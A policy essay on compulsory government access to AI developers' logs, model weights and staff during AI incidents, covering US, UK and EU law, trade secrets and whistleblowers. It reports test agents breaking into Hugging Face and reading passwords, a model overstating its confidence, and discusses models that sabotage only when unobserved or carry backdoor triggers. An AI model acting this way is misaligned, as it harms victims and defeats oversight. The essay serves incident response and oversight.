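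Investigators should therefore start with what an agent did, such as the commands it ran and the accounts it opened, and treat its reasoning as evidence that may be unreliable. This limitation matters little on the first day, when an official trying to warn victims needs to know which passwords the agent took and can find out why later.

### What black-box testing misses

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argued for deeper access at a time when outside auditors of leading models mostly sent questions and read the answers. An auditor with white-box access can calculate which changes to an input would break a model's safeguards, while a black-box tester has to guess. The white-box auditor can also fine-tune the model to bring out hidden abilities and look inside it for explanations of its behaviour. The paper called for auditors to see training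 methods, data and internal test results as well.

Later work has supported their criticism of black-box tests. UK AISI acknowledged that its methods at the time might miss sabotage by a sophisticated model that acts only when it rates its chance of success as high. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic gave an earlier model a 24-hour review before wider internal use, but saw the most worrying behaviour only later, while monitoring the model in use. The institute wants oversight to rely more on live records of what models do. This is a good reason to give investigators logs, but it only partly supports giving them white-box access.

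The promised explanations of a model's behavior from its internals have been slower to arrive. Ortega wrote in 2025 that no tool could reliably explain why a model had produced a given output. Ortega's incident regime would include some white-box access, to speed up black-box testing. By 2026 Anthropic could translate a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, into paragraphs of ordinary language. Applied to the PyPI incident, these tools gave weak evidence that Mythos 5 was sometimes less sure than it claimed to be. But their output can include fabrications, and Anthropic still trusted the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions more.

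White-box inspection would rarely change what officials do in the first week of a crisis. The strongest reason to want it early is suspicion that someone has tampered with the model, for example by training it to misbehave when a prompt contains a secret phrase. A black-box tester who doesn't know the phrase could easily miss the tampering.

### Thirteen minutes to copy, and then what?

If a model's weights contain a trillion numbers, called parameters, and its developer stores each in one byte, the weights take up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying them over a 10-gigabit-per-second link would take about 13 minutes, or about 27 minutes at two bytes per parameter. Either copy would fit on a portable drive.

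Running the model is much harder. Just holding a one-terabyte model takes ten accelerators, the chips that run large models, if each has 100 gigabytes of memory. An authority would need more accelerators to store the agents' working memory and to run hundreds of replays at once, as AISI did. It would also need software that can run the model, and possibly help from the developer's engineers to set it up. Finding a secure cluster could take more than a month, even if the weights arrive within hours.

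It makes more sense for the investigators to work in the developer's office, use its cluster, and take away only their results. Assume that each transcript is 5 megabytes and that the room's only outgoing link is deliberately limited to 10 megabits a second. Sending a thousand transcripts would take a little over an hour. Sending the weights would take more than nine days, long enough for someone to notice, whereas on the fast link a thief could finish before the on-call engineer understood the alert.

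The main drawback is that the developer controls the machines, so an investigator who sends queries from outside can't be sure that the model answering is the one that caused the incident. Inspectors on the premises can check this with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. They would compare the hash of the preserved weights with the one in the incident logs, if the developer had recorded it, and watch engineers load those weights.

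The same method would help identify the stolen copy in the earlier example. If police seized the rented server, they could calculate the fingerprint of the file on it and ask the developer for the fingerprint of the original. A match would prove that they had found the model, and neither side would have to send the weights. If the thief had fine-tuned or compressed the copy, the fingerprints would differ, and experts would have to compare the two sets of weights directly.

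In future, chips might provide this assurance. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes designs that could let auditors run sophisticated evaluations without direct access to the weights. It also lists many unsolved problems, including how to stop a well-funded owner from tampering with the hardware, so governments should not count on this in a crisis any time soon.

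Inspection would need preparation too. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) rated 13 tasks a government might face in various AI emergencies. They judged that in the vast majority of cases the government could not act in time without preparing first, and that the outlook was worse for tasks involving companies' AI infrastructure. This was a small pilot, with at most two ratings for each item, but the conclusion is easy to believe, because a team that has never seen a developer's systems would spend its first days getting accounts and learning the tools.

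Officials would be justified in demanding a copy of the weights if the developer were going bankrupt, if they had good evidence that it was altering the model between tests, or if it refused to admit inspectors. But a company that defies an inspection order will probably also defy an order to hand over the weights, its most valuable file.

### Where the logs run out

Logs are only useful if they exist and someone can find the right ones. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts from hacking tests and found three incidents. The search missed a batch of transcripts, which turned out in August to contain a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, of which software flagged 9.2 million for Claude to read more closely, and found nothing else as serious. If an authority had asked in July how many incidents there were, the company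 would have unknowingly given the wrong number. An authority should therefore ask which records the company searched as well as what it found.

Some logs will be gone. A developer may delete records after a fixed period to protect its users, or may have promised a business customer that it would keep none. If an attacker used that customer's account, investigators would have to reconstruct the attack from the victims' logs. They could still replay parts of it on the same model, but they would have to guess what instructions the model had received.

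Private data was a fairly small problem in the AISI case, because the transcripts came from a test. AISI and Anthropic still let only a few researchers at each organisation read the unredacted versions, and a larger group worked from redacted ones. AISI based all its results on the unredacted versions. The logs of a product with hundreds of millions of users contain medical questions, business plans and arguments with spouses. A demand limited to one account, one period or traffic to one victim would exclude nearly all of this material. Redaction also helps, but it can remove the username or address that links two attacks, so at least a few investigators need the originals.

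If the model is open-weight, investigators can start black-box tests, fine-tuning and white-box inspection on the first day without asking the developer, but the developer has no record of how the model was used. The attacker may also have fine-tuned the model, in which case the public version is not the one they used. The useful evidence would then be on the attacker's server or with the company that rented it to them.

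## Can a developer's staff be made to answer questions?

An American authority with subpoena power can make a developer's engineers testify, but an engineer who might face criminal charges can refuse to answer until the government grants immunity. Arranging immunity could easily take longer than the emergency lasts. Engineers with little to fear from answering would answer faster, so it matters a lot how the authority can later use what they say.

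Logs of an agent's actions rarely show why a person dismissed a warning. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test whose agents later broke into Hugging Face. Only those staff could explain what they had checked, whether anyone disagreed and which fixes had already failed. Testimony can also save time, because someone who built the test environment might know immediately which other machines shared its passwords, while an outsider could spend days finding out.

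People misremember, and different teams at OpenAI knew different parts of what happened. An investigator would therefore need to question several people separately, preferably before they compared accounts, and check their answers against the logs.

### Interviews before anything goes wrong

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposed that a US agency regularly interview employees at the top three to five developers, perhaps monthly. Officials would ask employees which of a model's abilities most impressed or worried them, how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, and about its safety plans and culture. The proposal draws on nuclear power and aviation, where inspectors already interview staff.

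The argument for requiring staff to answer questions is that researchers are often the first to see a risk. President Biden's executive order required developers to share the results of formal safety tests, but a worrying ability that someone noticed by chance during training could have gone unreported. A good interviewer might have learned about it from staff.

Wasil and colleagues also want a telephone hotline whose staff can recognise an AI emergency. In one of their scenarios, employees fear that their company will let a dangerous system do research by itself, but don't know who in government to tell. An official they do reach may not understand the danger or know which colleague to alert. Adding trained people to an existing line, such as the FBI's for internet crime, would reduce both problems cheaply.

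Their most demanding idea is to station inspectors inside the companies, like the roughly 150 resident inspectors of America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Those inspectors read operators' logbooks, watch tests and repairs, ask employees about safety concerns, and make the agency's first assessment when something goes wrong. To keep them independent, the agency discourages them from socialising with plant staff and limits each posting to seven years. A federal regulation, reproduced by FindLaw, gives them "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", once they pass the site's identity and security checks.

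*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes something similar for AI. Teams of federal examiners would work inside the most advanced developers, with full access to facilities and models, and would look only at national security. The framework does not mention requiring staff to answer the examiners' questions, which would be a serious omission from any law based on it.

Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, funded by Britain's AISI, explored researchers' predictions. Researchers talk more readily about the future than about their employer's mistakes, so a government that asked about failed safeguards would probably hear less, especially if a manager was in the room. Wasil and colleagues don't specify whether employees could decline an interview.

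Emergency questioning would be much narrower than a monthly interview, in which the interviewer can ask what worries someone and let them talk for an hour. On the first day of an attack, an official needs to ask a particular engineer which machines the AI agents can still reach, and get an answer that afternoon. Regular interviews would help mainly by showing officials which engineer to call.

### What American law allows

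The Fifth Amendment protects people, but not companies, from having to incriminate themselves, so a developer can't refuse to hand over its logs on the grounds that they show it broke the law. The Supreme Court held in *Braswell v. United States* (1988) that an employee who looks after company records must produce them even if they incriminate the employee personally.

Under the Defense Production Act, for example, officials can demand sworn testimony, but a witness may refuse to give answers that could help convict them of a crime. Fear of being fired or sued is not grounds for refusing. Most of OpenAI's engineers were probably at little risk of prosecution, since hacking offences generally require intent and nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. But a careful lawyer might still have advised them to stay silent until the facts were clear, particularly anyone who had deleted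 files.

The government can overcome a refusal by granting immunity. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that officials may compel testimony if prosecutors can't use it, or any evidence it leads them to, in a criminal case against the witness. A federal agency needs the attorney general's approval to grant immunity. The process could be quick if the Justice Department had agreed in advance whom to call, but prosecutors are often reluctant to protect someone before they know what that person did.

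Congressional committees have good reason to be careful about granting immunity. Congress gave immunity to Oliver North, a White House aide, to hear his testimony about secret arms sales to Iran. A jury later convicted North, but an appeals court set the convictions aside because his televised testimony might have influenced trial witnesses. A Senate investigation of OpenAI was under way by 10 September, according to International Business Times' *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026). If a committee gave an executive immunity and questioned them in public, it could become much harder to prosecute that executive later.

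Legal privilege would also survive an emergency. It protects confidential conversations in which employees help the company's lawyers give it legal advice. But in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court said that it does not protect the underlying facts. An engineer who told a company lawyer about a failed fix must still tell an investigator about the fix, but need not reveal what they said to the lawyer. Companies often put lawyers in charge of internal inquiries, so officials may be unable to read the interview notes. Officials should therefore interview employees themselves rather than wait for the company to finish.

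#### Searching without a warrant

The Fourth Amendment separately limits officials who want to enter an office or inspect records. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city rule that made hotels show their guest registers to any police officer on demand. An owner who refused could get six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. The Court rejected the rule because owners could not have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced a penalty.

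The review has to be available, but it takes place only if the business objects. An official can start with a subpoena, usually a simple form, without probable cause to think that anyone has broken a rule. Federal bodies had about 335 separate powers to issue such subpoenas, according to a 2002 Justice Department report that the Court cited. A law that let an agency send a subpoena to every frontier developer on the day of an attack could probably pass this test if companies could challenge the demand before being fined.

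The Court also said that if officers reasonably suspect a hotel will alter its register while a judge considers the objection, they can guard the register until the hearing. The equivalent for a developer would be an order to freeze the relevant logs and model versions, though a cluster of thousands of machines would be much harder to guard than a single book.

In a real emergency, officers need neither a warrant nor a prior hearing. If an AI agent were disrupting a hospital's systems and officers could stop it only by entering a developer's control room, a court would probably accept their entering without a warrant. It would be less likely to do so if the attack had ended a week earlier and officials wanted to know whom to blame. Urgency excuses only the search, so an engineer whom officers find in the control room still has the right not to incriminate themselves.

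The rules are looser for "closely regulated" industries, but the Court said it had recognised only four in 45 years: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and car junkyards. In *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required*, Little reads *Patel* as narrowing this exception. It is doubtful that AI developers would qualify as a fifth, because most laws about them are new. Even in a closely regulated industry, warrantless inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and regular enough that officials can't single out a company they dislike.

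Nuclear operators must admit resident inspectors as a condition of their federal licence. American AI developers need no such licence, so Congress would have to create the duty by statute and defend it in court. Stationing an inspector on site every working day, under written rules, would at least be easier to defend than making occasional surprise visits.

### Britain and the European Union

British law often compels answers and then restricts their use. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, an inspector investigating a factory accident can require a worker to answer questions and sign a declaration that the answers are true, but courts can't admit those answers as evidence against the worker. The European Court of Human Rights pushed other British laws towards similar limits in *Saunders v United Kingdom* (1996), when it held that prosecutors had made a businessman's trial unfair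 by using answers that inspectors had forced him to give. Ministers could copy the health and safety rule into the regulations under the AI-agent clause, which would let inspectors interview people. Officials then wouldn't have to negotiate immunity with each witness.

EU law gives companies slightly more protection than American law does. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), a competition case, the EU's top court held that the European Commission could demand facts and documents from a company but could not make it admit to an infringement. The same limit probably applies to the AI Act, since it too can lead to large fines. The Commission could ask a developer when its agents reached the internet, but not whether the developer had broken its duty to prevent this. Even for permitted questions, the Commission cannot insist that a particular engineer answer, because the AI Act lets the company choose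 who replies.

### Finding causes or finding fault

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates the causes of air crashes. It can subpoena witnesses, but it can't fine an airline or suspend a pilot's licence. Federal law keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages. Engineers from the airline and the manufacturer usually join the investigation because they know the aircraft best, but the board doesn't allow the companies' lawyers or insurers on the team.

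CNAS recommended that the US government set up a way to review AI incidents and learn from them. It would make sense for these reviews to separate finding causes from assigning blame, as the NTSB does, because the most useful admissions are often embarrassing. An engineer who ignored an alert is more likely to admit it to someone who can't punish them. The developer's own experts could also help read unfamiliar logs.

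This protection is incomplete. Lawyers in a damages case can still use many of the facts that NTSB investigators collect, and prosecutors can open their own case. A developer facing billions of dollars in claims might therefore stay cautious even if the investigators had no power to fine it. Company engineers who join the investigation team could also steer the team away from their own mistakes.

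In a regulatory investigation, the people asking the questions can also impose penalties or bring a case. California's attorney general, for example, subpoenaed OpenAI before the state sued it. Anyone answering that subpoena had good reason to have a lawyer check every sentence. Such answers tend to be accurate but narrow and slow to arrive. However, the threat of a fine may make a company search its files properly when it would have ignored a voluntary request. Of the two designs, only a regulatory investigation can punish a company for hiding an incident. If OpenAI's executives pressed staff to keep quiet about the posts on the German website, as unnamed employees alleged, a report on technical causes would be a poor response.

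A government could start with protected interviews and bring enforcement cases later. In the first days, fact-finders would question staff under a rule that nobody could use a person's answers to punish that person, unless they lied. Logs, messages and other records would get no such protection, so a regulator could still build a case from them. The regulator would have to keep its team away from the protected interviews, to avoid the problem that got North's conviction overturned. A careless engineer would sometimes escape punishment, but that seems acceptable if it means learning a day earlier that a second model has the same stolen keys.

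### Staff who come forward

Employees can also go to the authorities without being asked, but they may risk a great deal. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, put nearly $2 million of equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

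More recently, twenty House Democrats pressed OpenAI over safety researchers it had fired and asked Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers and so is hardly neutral, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the firings show the danger of leaving oversight to the companies. Whatever OpenAI's reasons were, the firings may make the researchers' colleagues hesitate to call an official.

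American law protects whistleblowers unevenly. Most state laws cover only reports of illegal conduct, and much of what worries AI researchers is legal. California's SB 53 goes further, but it covers only reports of dangers arising from a catastrophic risk, as the act defines it, and of breaches of the act itself. It protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The responders who found in early July that someone had taken over Artifactory might not have qualified, because they were infrastructure staff dealing with what looked like an ordinary intrusion.

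Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would be considerably broader. It would protect an employee who reasonably believes there is a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. It would also stop companies from using arbitration clauses signed in advance to keep disputes private. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Covering contractors is valuable because outside testers and security firms may see a problem before the developer's leaders do. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive covers people who report breaches of the AI Act.

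Better whistleblower protection would bring in more warnings, but not necessarily the ones an official needs during an attack. On 5 October Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, told New York City Council that companies don't know how to stop AI systems from pursuing goals nobody gave them, according to Jamaica Observer's *‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower* (2026). Gioino (2026), in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not say at the same hearing how large the risk was. Such testimony can persuade lawmakers to act, but an official tracing stolen passwords would learn more from the staff on call at the time.

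A whistleblower also has to realise there is something to report. In early July, nobody at OpenAI had yet connected the warning signs. ARI (2026) and other groups told Senate leaders in September that companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. Outsiders may not know which team runs such a model, so they can't address a subpoena to the right engineer.

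The law could fix part of this problem cheaply by requiring each developer to keep a current list of the people responsible for incident response, test environments and each model in use, including research prototypes. New York and Illinois already require large developers to name contacts, and the list would build on that. In an emergency, an official should be able to make a developer hand over the list and the current on-call rota within an hour, and then phone the engineers directly.

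## How can trade secrets and model security survive disclosure to government?

In an emergency, officials can usually learn what they need without taking away a developer's most valuable files. If they do take secrets, the law protects fairly well against publication, but much less against theft or against officials using the secrets for other purposes.

Disclosure to government carries three risks that call for different precautions. A competitor might learn a commercial secret, such as how a developer trains its models. An attacker might steal the government's copy of model weights or its details of an unfixed software flaw. Officials might collect logs to stop an attack, then use them in an unrelated lawsuit or for spying. The threat of jail may deter an official from leaking to a competitor, but it won't stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing weights.

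### Keeping secrets from competitors

In the United States, the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal business secrets they learn at work. Offenders face a fine, up to a year in jail or both, and must be removed from their jobs, according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises federal statutes. Prosecutors rarely use the act. TRAC, a research group that follows federal prosecutions, listed two prosecutions under it in part of fiscal year 2026.

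The act has gaps that matter for AI. It bans only disclosures "not authorized by law", so another statute can permit disclosure. The act's text, as given in NASA's *Disclosure of Confidential Information*, covers federal employees and a few specific groups of outsiders, but not state officials or contractors in general. An agency with few AI specialists would depend on contractors, some of whom may also work for rival developers. Each contractor should sign a confidentiality agreement before seeing any of a developer's information.

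Rivals can also request a company's information from the government, since the Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request a federal agency's records. However, Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The Supreme Court made this exemption much broader in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), which arose from a South Dakota newspaper's request for every grocery store's yearly food stamp sales. According to National Law Review, the government no longer has to show that release would cause substantial competitive harm. The decision overturned more than forty years of precedent, according to the Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling*.

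Information now counts as confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and provides it under an assurance of privacy. The Court left open what kind of assurance is enough. According to Mondaq's *Department of Justice issues new guidance on Exemption 4*, the Justice Department's answer is that information a company normally keeps private qualifies unless the government indicated at the time that it would publish it. An official drafting an emergency demand should therefore promise confidentiality in it and, if the agency plans a public report, specify what the report might include.

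Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act covers only commercial or financial information. Test results for a product would usually qualify, but an agent's log of its attack on a hospital might not, and the agency would then need another exemption, such as the one for law enforcement records. States have their own public records laws. California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's law, but logs obtained under a new power would need their own exemption.

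Section 705 of the Defense Production Act separately bars officials from publishing or disclosing information that a company supplies and asks to keep confidential. An official who wilfully does so risks a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The president can lift the protection if he or she decides that secrecy is against the interest of the national defence. A developer should keep a standard confidentiality request ready, because engineers answering urgent questions could easily forget to make one.

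In Europe, Article 78 of the AI Act does more to limit what officials collect. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, must protect it with adequate cybersecurity, and must delete it once they no longer need it. They must also protect trade secrets, including source code. But the article sets no deadline for deletion, so an official could keep logs for years by arguing that an investigation was still open. The article also allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it.

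In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the US government may owe compensation if it discloses trade secrets that a company submitted under a promise of confidentiality. Compensation might be adequate if a developer's customer list leaked, but it would not recover a stolen model.

### Would the government's copy be safer?

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, describes 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from bribing staff to exploiting unknown software flaws. It recommends, among other measures, keeping few copies of the weights and letting few people reach them, and giving officials a copy goes against both.

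*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) reports a RAND finding that developers may need government help to stop a well-resourced state from stealing their model weights. Agencies can provide this help while the weights stay on the developer's own machines. They can warn the developer about spies, test its defences and vet its staff.

Recent break-ins suggest that neither AI companies nor government agencies are very secure. In July, OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets on a cluster of the company's own machines. In November, the CIA and at least two other American spy agencies discovered a breach that exposed unclassified information (The Straits Times, *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information*, 2026). The attackers may have used an AI hacking tool called Artex. Someone attacked the Treasury within hours (Ancell, *US Treasury hit with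 cyberattack hours after CIA breach*, 2026).

The breach at the spy agencies did not affect classified systems, according to a source cited in *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The security of a model's weights would therefore depend heavily on which government system held them. The National Security Agency (NSA) might well protect them better than their developer does, but a state emergency office with an ordinary network almost certainly would not.

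Even a very secure agency adds to the risk of theft, because a thief needs only one copy. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has a 5% chance of losing its weights in a given year and an agency has a 1% chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least one copy is 1 − (0.95 × 0.99), or about 6%. The agency's copy therefore raises the total risk by almost a fifth. If the agency deletes its copy after a month, the added risk falls from about one percentage point to less than a tenth of a point.

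This calculation probably makes the agency look more secure than it would be, because if officials gathered model weights from several developers in one building, that building would be a more attractive target than any single company.

Vulnerability details are harder to protect than model weights because they are small. A deliberately slow network link can stop someone from quietly removing a terabyte of weights, but a description of a software flaw may fit on one page, and a visitor could memorise it. Restricting who can read such a description therefore matters more than controlling where the file is kept.

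### Looking without taking

Most of the precautions in the table work best together.

| Arrangement | How it reduces the danger | Main weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection at the developer's offices | No copy of the weights leaves | The developer controls the machines and can see what interests officials | Weights and large sets of logs |
| A secure room run by the government | Machines have no outside connection | It creates another copy and takes time to equip | A developer that is obstructing or going bankrupt |
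| Queries that the developer runs under supervision | Officials receive only the answers | An engineer may search too narrowly | The first hours |
| Logged access | Investigators can trace a leak | It does not prevent the leak | Every visit and every file |
| A deletion deadline | Thieves have less time | Forgotten backups may survive | Any copy that officials keep |

American patent courts have long dealt with a similar problem, because companies suing each other often need to inspect the other side's source code. Under the model order of the federal court for northern California, the owner puts the code on a computer with no internet connection in a locked room. The other side's lawyers and approved experts read it there, may request limited portions on paper, and record who has seen it. People who see certain technical secrets may not help write related patents for two years after the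 case ends.

A similar restriction would help with outside AI experts. An evaluator who learned a developer's training methods during an emergency could agree not to work on the same methods for a competitor for a year or two. The agency would have to pay enough to make this acceptable, because the best evaluators have plenty of other offers.

Inspection rooms are too slow for the first day, when supervised queries work better. On 16 July, an official could have watched by video while each frontier developer searched its network logs for connections to Hugging Face. A developer that found nothing suspicious would have given a one-line answer and kept its logs.

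The official would need a way to check whether the search worked. Hugging Face could have given the official the time of an ordinary download by the same company, without telling the engineers. If the search had missed that download, it might have missed the attack too.

A deletion deadline is compatible with a preservation duty if the two apply to different copies. The developer keeps the original in secure storage, and officials delete their copy when they finish with it. Officials should keep the file's cryptographic hash so they can check later whether the developer has altered the original.

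Secure channels can also be fast if a government builds them beforehand. Hastings-Woodhouse describes CRITIC, a system the United States set up in 1959 to carry urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. An AI agency could receive a developer's first answers through a similar system, which would be much safer than email.

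### When officials want it for something else

CIRCIA, the American law on cyber incident reports, limits how governments can use the reports companies send to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. Governments can't use a report to fine or otherwise regulate the company that sent it, unless the regulator accepts reports to CISA as meeting its own reporting rules. Nobody can use the report as evidence in a lawsuit. Officials may still use it to deal with cyber threats, prevent serious harm or prosecute crimes arising from the incident.

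A company that makes CISA issue a subpoena loses much of this protection, because the agency can pass the answers to prosecutors and regulators. An emergency information power could copy this arrangement, so that only developers that answered on time were assured that regulators could not use their answers against them. Regulators could still build a case from other evidence.

Britain limits who can receive information and why. Under the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, a regulator may share information for listed purposes, such as national security or investigating crime, and may share only what is relevant and proportionate. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill's limits on sharing abroad would still let information go to the United States. A British court could do very little if an American agency then used a hospital's logs for another purpose. Where it can, the regulator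 should therefore answer American officials' questions instead of sending them records. To find an attacking server, those officials may need its address but not the names of the patients whose records it copied.

Court approval is a stronger safeguard, and American tax law combines it with an emergency exception. Officials investigating crimes unrelated to tax generally need a judge's order to see a person's tax return, but the tax agency can alert law enforcement without one if someone is in imminent danger of death or injury. A similar rule for AI would let officials use a company's logs to warn a hospital at once, but require a judge's order before they used the same logs in a fraud case.

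A live feed of logs is especially easy to misuse, because officials could leave it running after the danger has passed. O'Gara and colleagues raise a similar worry about chips that report on their own use, which governments could use for surveillance if designers are careless. The legal authority for a feed should expire after a few days unless a judge renews it.

Someone also has to check whether officials follow these rules. The Commerce Department had published no details of its section 705 reporting requirements for AI developers when *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* appeared. Withholding them protected companies' secrets but prevented outsiders from judging whether the department was asking for too much.

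Reporting to legislators would help protect companies' secrets. Within a month of each emergency, an agency could tell a small committee whom it had questioned, what material it still held and whether anyone had used that material for another purpose. The report should leave out the secrets themselves, because agencies can't use the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for trade secrets (Exemption 4) to withhold information from Congress, and the Constitution protects members from prosecution or lawsuits over what they reveal in a speech in Congress.

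### The cryptography findings of December 2026

While testing unreleased models in recent months, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to a joint statement of 5 December from Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI, the companies promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to reveal and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods.

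Google also reported progress in this area, to a lesser extent, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). The reports went to the NSA and CAISI, and the discussions stayed secret for months. The public learned of the discoveries on 2 December, from a joint statement by the NSA and two other agencies. The discoveries affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but pose no immediate and widespread threat, according to the passages quoted in *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026).

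No law seems to have forced the companies to do this, but the case is still relevant to compulsory disclosure because it shows that a government can keep a very valuable finding quiet while it prepares a warning. It is weaker evidence about the security of model weights, since the government could understand the mathematics without a copy of the model.

It made sense for the companies to tell the government first, because attackers could have started using published methods within days, while organisations may take years to replace their encryption. But defenders need to know which algorithms are affected, and *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) complains that neither NIST, which sets the civilian standards, nor the two companies named them.

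People tried to guess the weaknesses anyway. The chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that the government had briefed, advised people to assume that they affected RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main kinds on the web. The security expert Bruce Schneier relayed a tip that one widely used elliptic curve was broken. Soghoian fears that such partial information will push organisations into rushed upgrades that take important systems down.

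Naming the algorithms would help attackers somewhat by showing them where to look. But the NSA's guidance had already listed methods to remove, and one cryptography engineer used that list to infer which curves were at risk. Once experts can make a good guess, silence mostly hurts defenders who don't know whom to believe. The government should probably now name the algorithms and keep the attack methods secret.

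#### The NSA's two jobs

The NSA protects American communications and breaks into other countries', and a report of a new weakness is useful for both. The government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for spying. Soghoian thinks the two options are not weighed evenly, and asks whether the NSA already knew about these weaknesses.

In this case, the NSA urged the owners of the most sensitive American networks to replace their encryption quickly, which it would not have done if it only wanted to exploit the flaw. Even so, developers and foreign governments will find it hard to trust an agency that could use what it receives for spying. A law could require that such reports go to CAISI first and forbid anyone from using them for spying until defenders had a fair chance to fix the problem. But CAISI might not understand the reports without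 help. VandeHei describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to deal with an unexpected encryption crisis.

Reporting the findings also affected the companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. VandeHei is less sure that all three did. The NSA is now considering rules that would give it a first look at significant findings and require security clearances for sensitive work. A clearance rule could exclude many researchers, because the United States normally grants clearances only to its citizens.

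OpenAI's Sam Altman accepts that the government should decide "who sees what when" in this field. Another developer might conclude that it could lose control of its research by reporting a discovery, and so stop looking for weaknesses or delay its report. An emergency information power should therefore separate the decision to demand facts from any decision to restrict research, which should have its own legal test and right of appeal.

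### Could the demand itself cause the leak?

A developer can reasonably object that compulsory access may cause the leak officials want to prevent. Every demand involves more people and machines, often while engineers are already fighting an intruder. Criminals can also forge demands. In 2021, hackers posing as police obtained customer data from Apple and Meta with fake emergency requests. A law that requires answers within an hour would encourage such forgeries. Developers should have time to verify a demand by calling the agency on a number they already have, and agencies should sign their demands digitally.

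The objection to disclosure is strongest when officials want to take away model weights or the details of an unfixed flaw, and much weaker for most of what they need on the first day. If agents have stolen a hospital's passwords, whoever controls the agents may already have them, so telling the hospital which passwords to change reveals almost nothing new to an attacker. The same is true of the time of the break-in and the address of the server the agents used.

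If developers refuse to answer even these questions, officials will still have to act, and may do so on poor evidence. The Commerce Department seems to have done this in its June order against two Anthropic models. Comparing those models with weaker ones early on would have put no weights at risk and might have spared the company eighteen days of lost access.

A sensible law would make the procedure stricter as the material becomes more dangerous to hold. Officials could ask about stolen passwords and live connections without going to court, and could read sensitive logs at the developer's offices. To take a copy of the model weights off site, they would need a judge's approval, and would have to show that inspection on site would not work and that they had a secure place to store the copy. Approval need not take long, since American judges can already approve search warrants by telephone.
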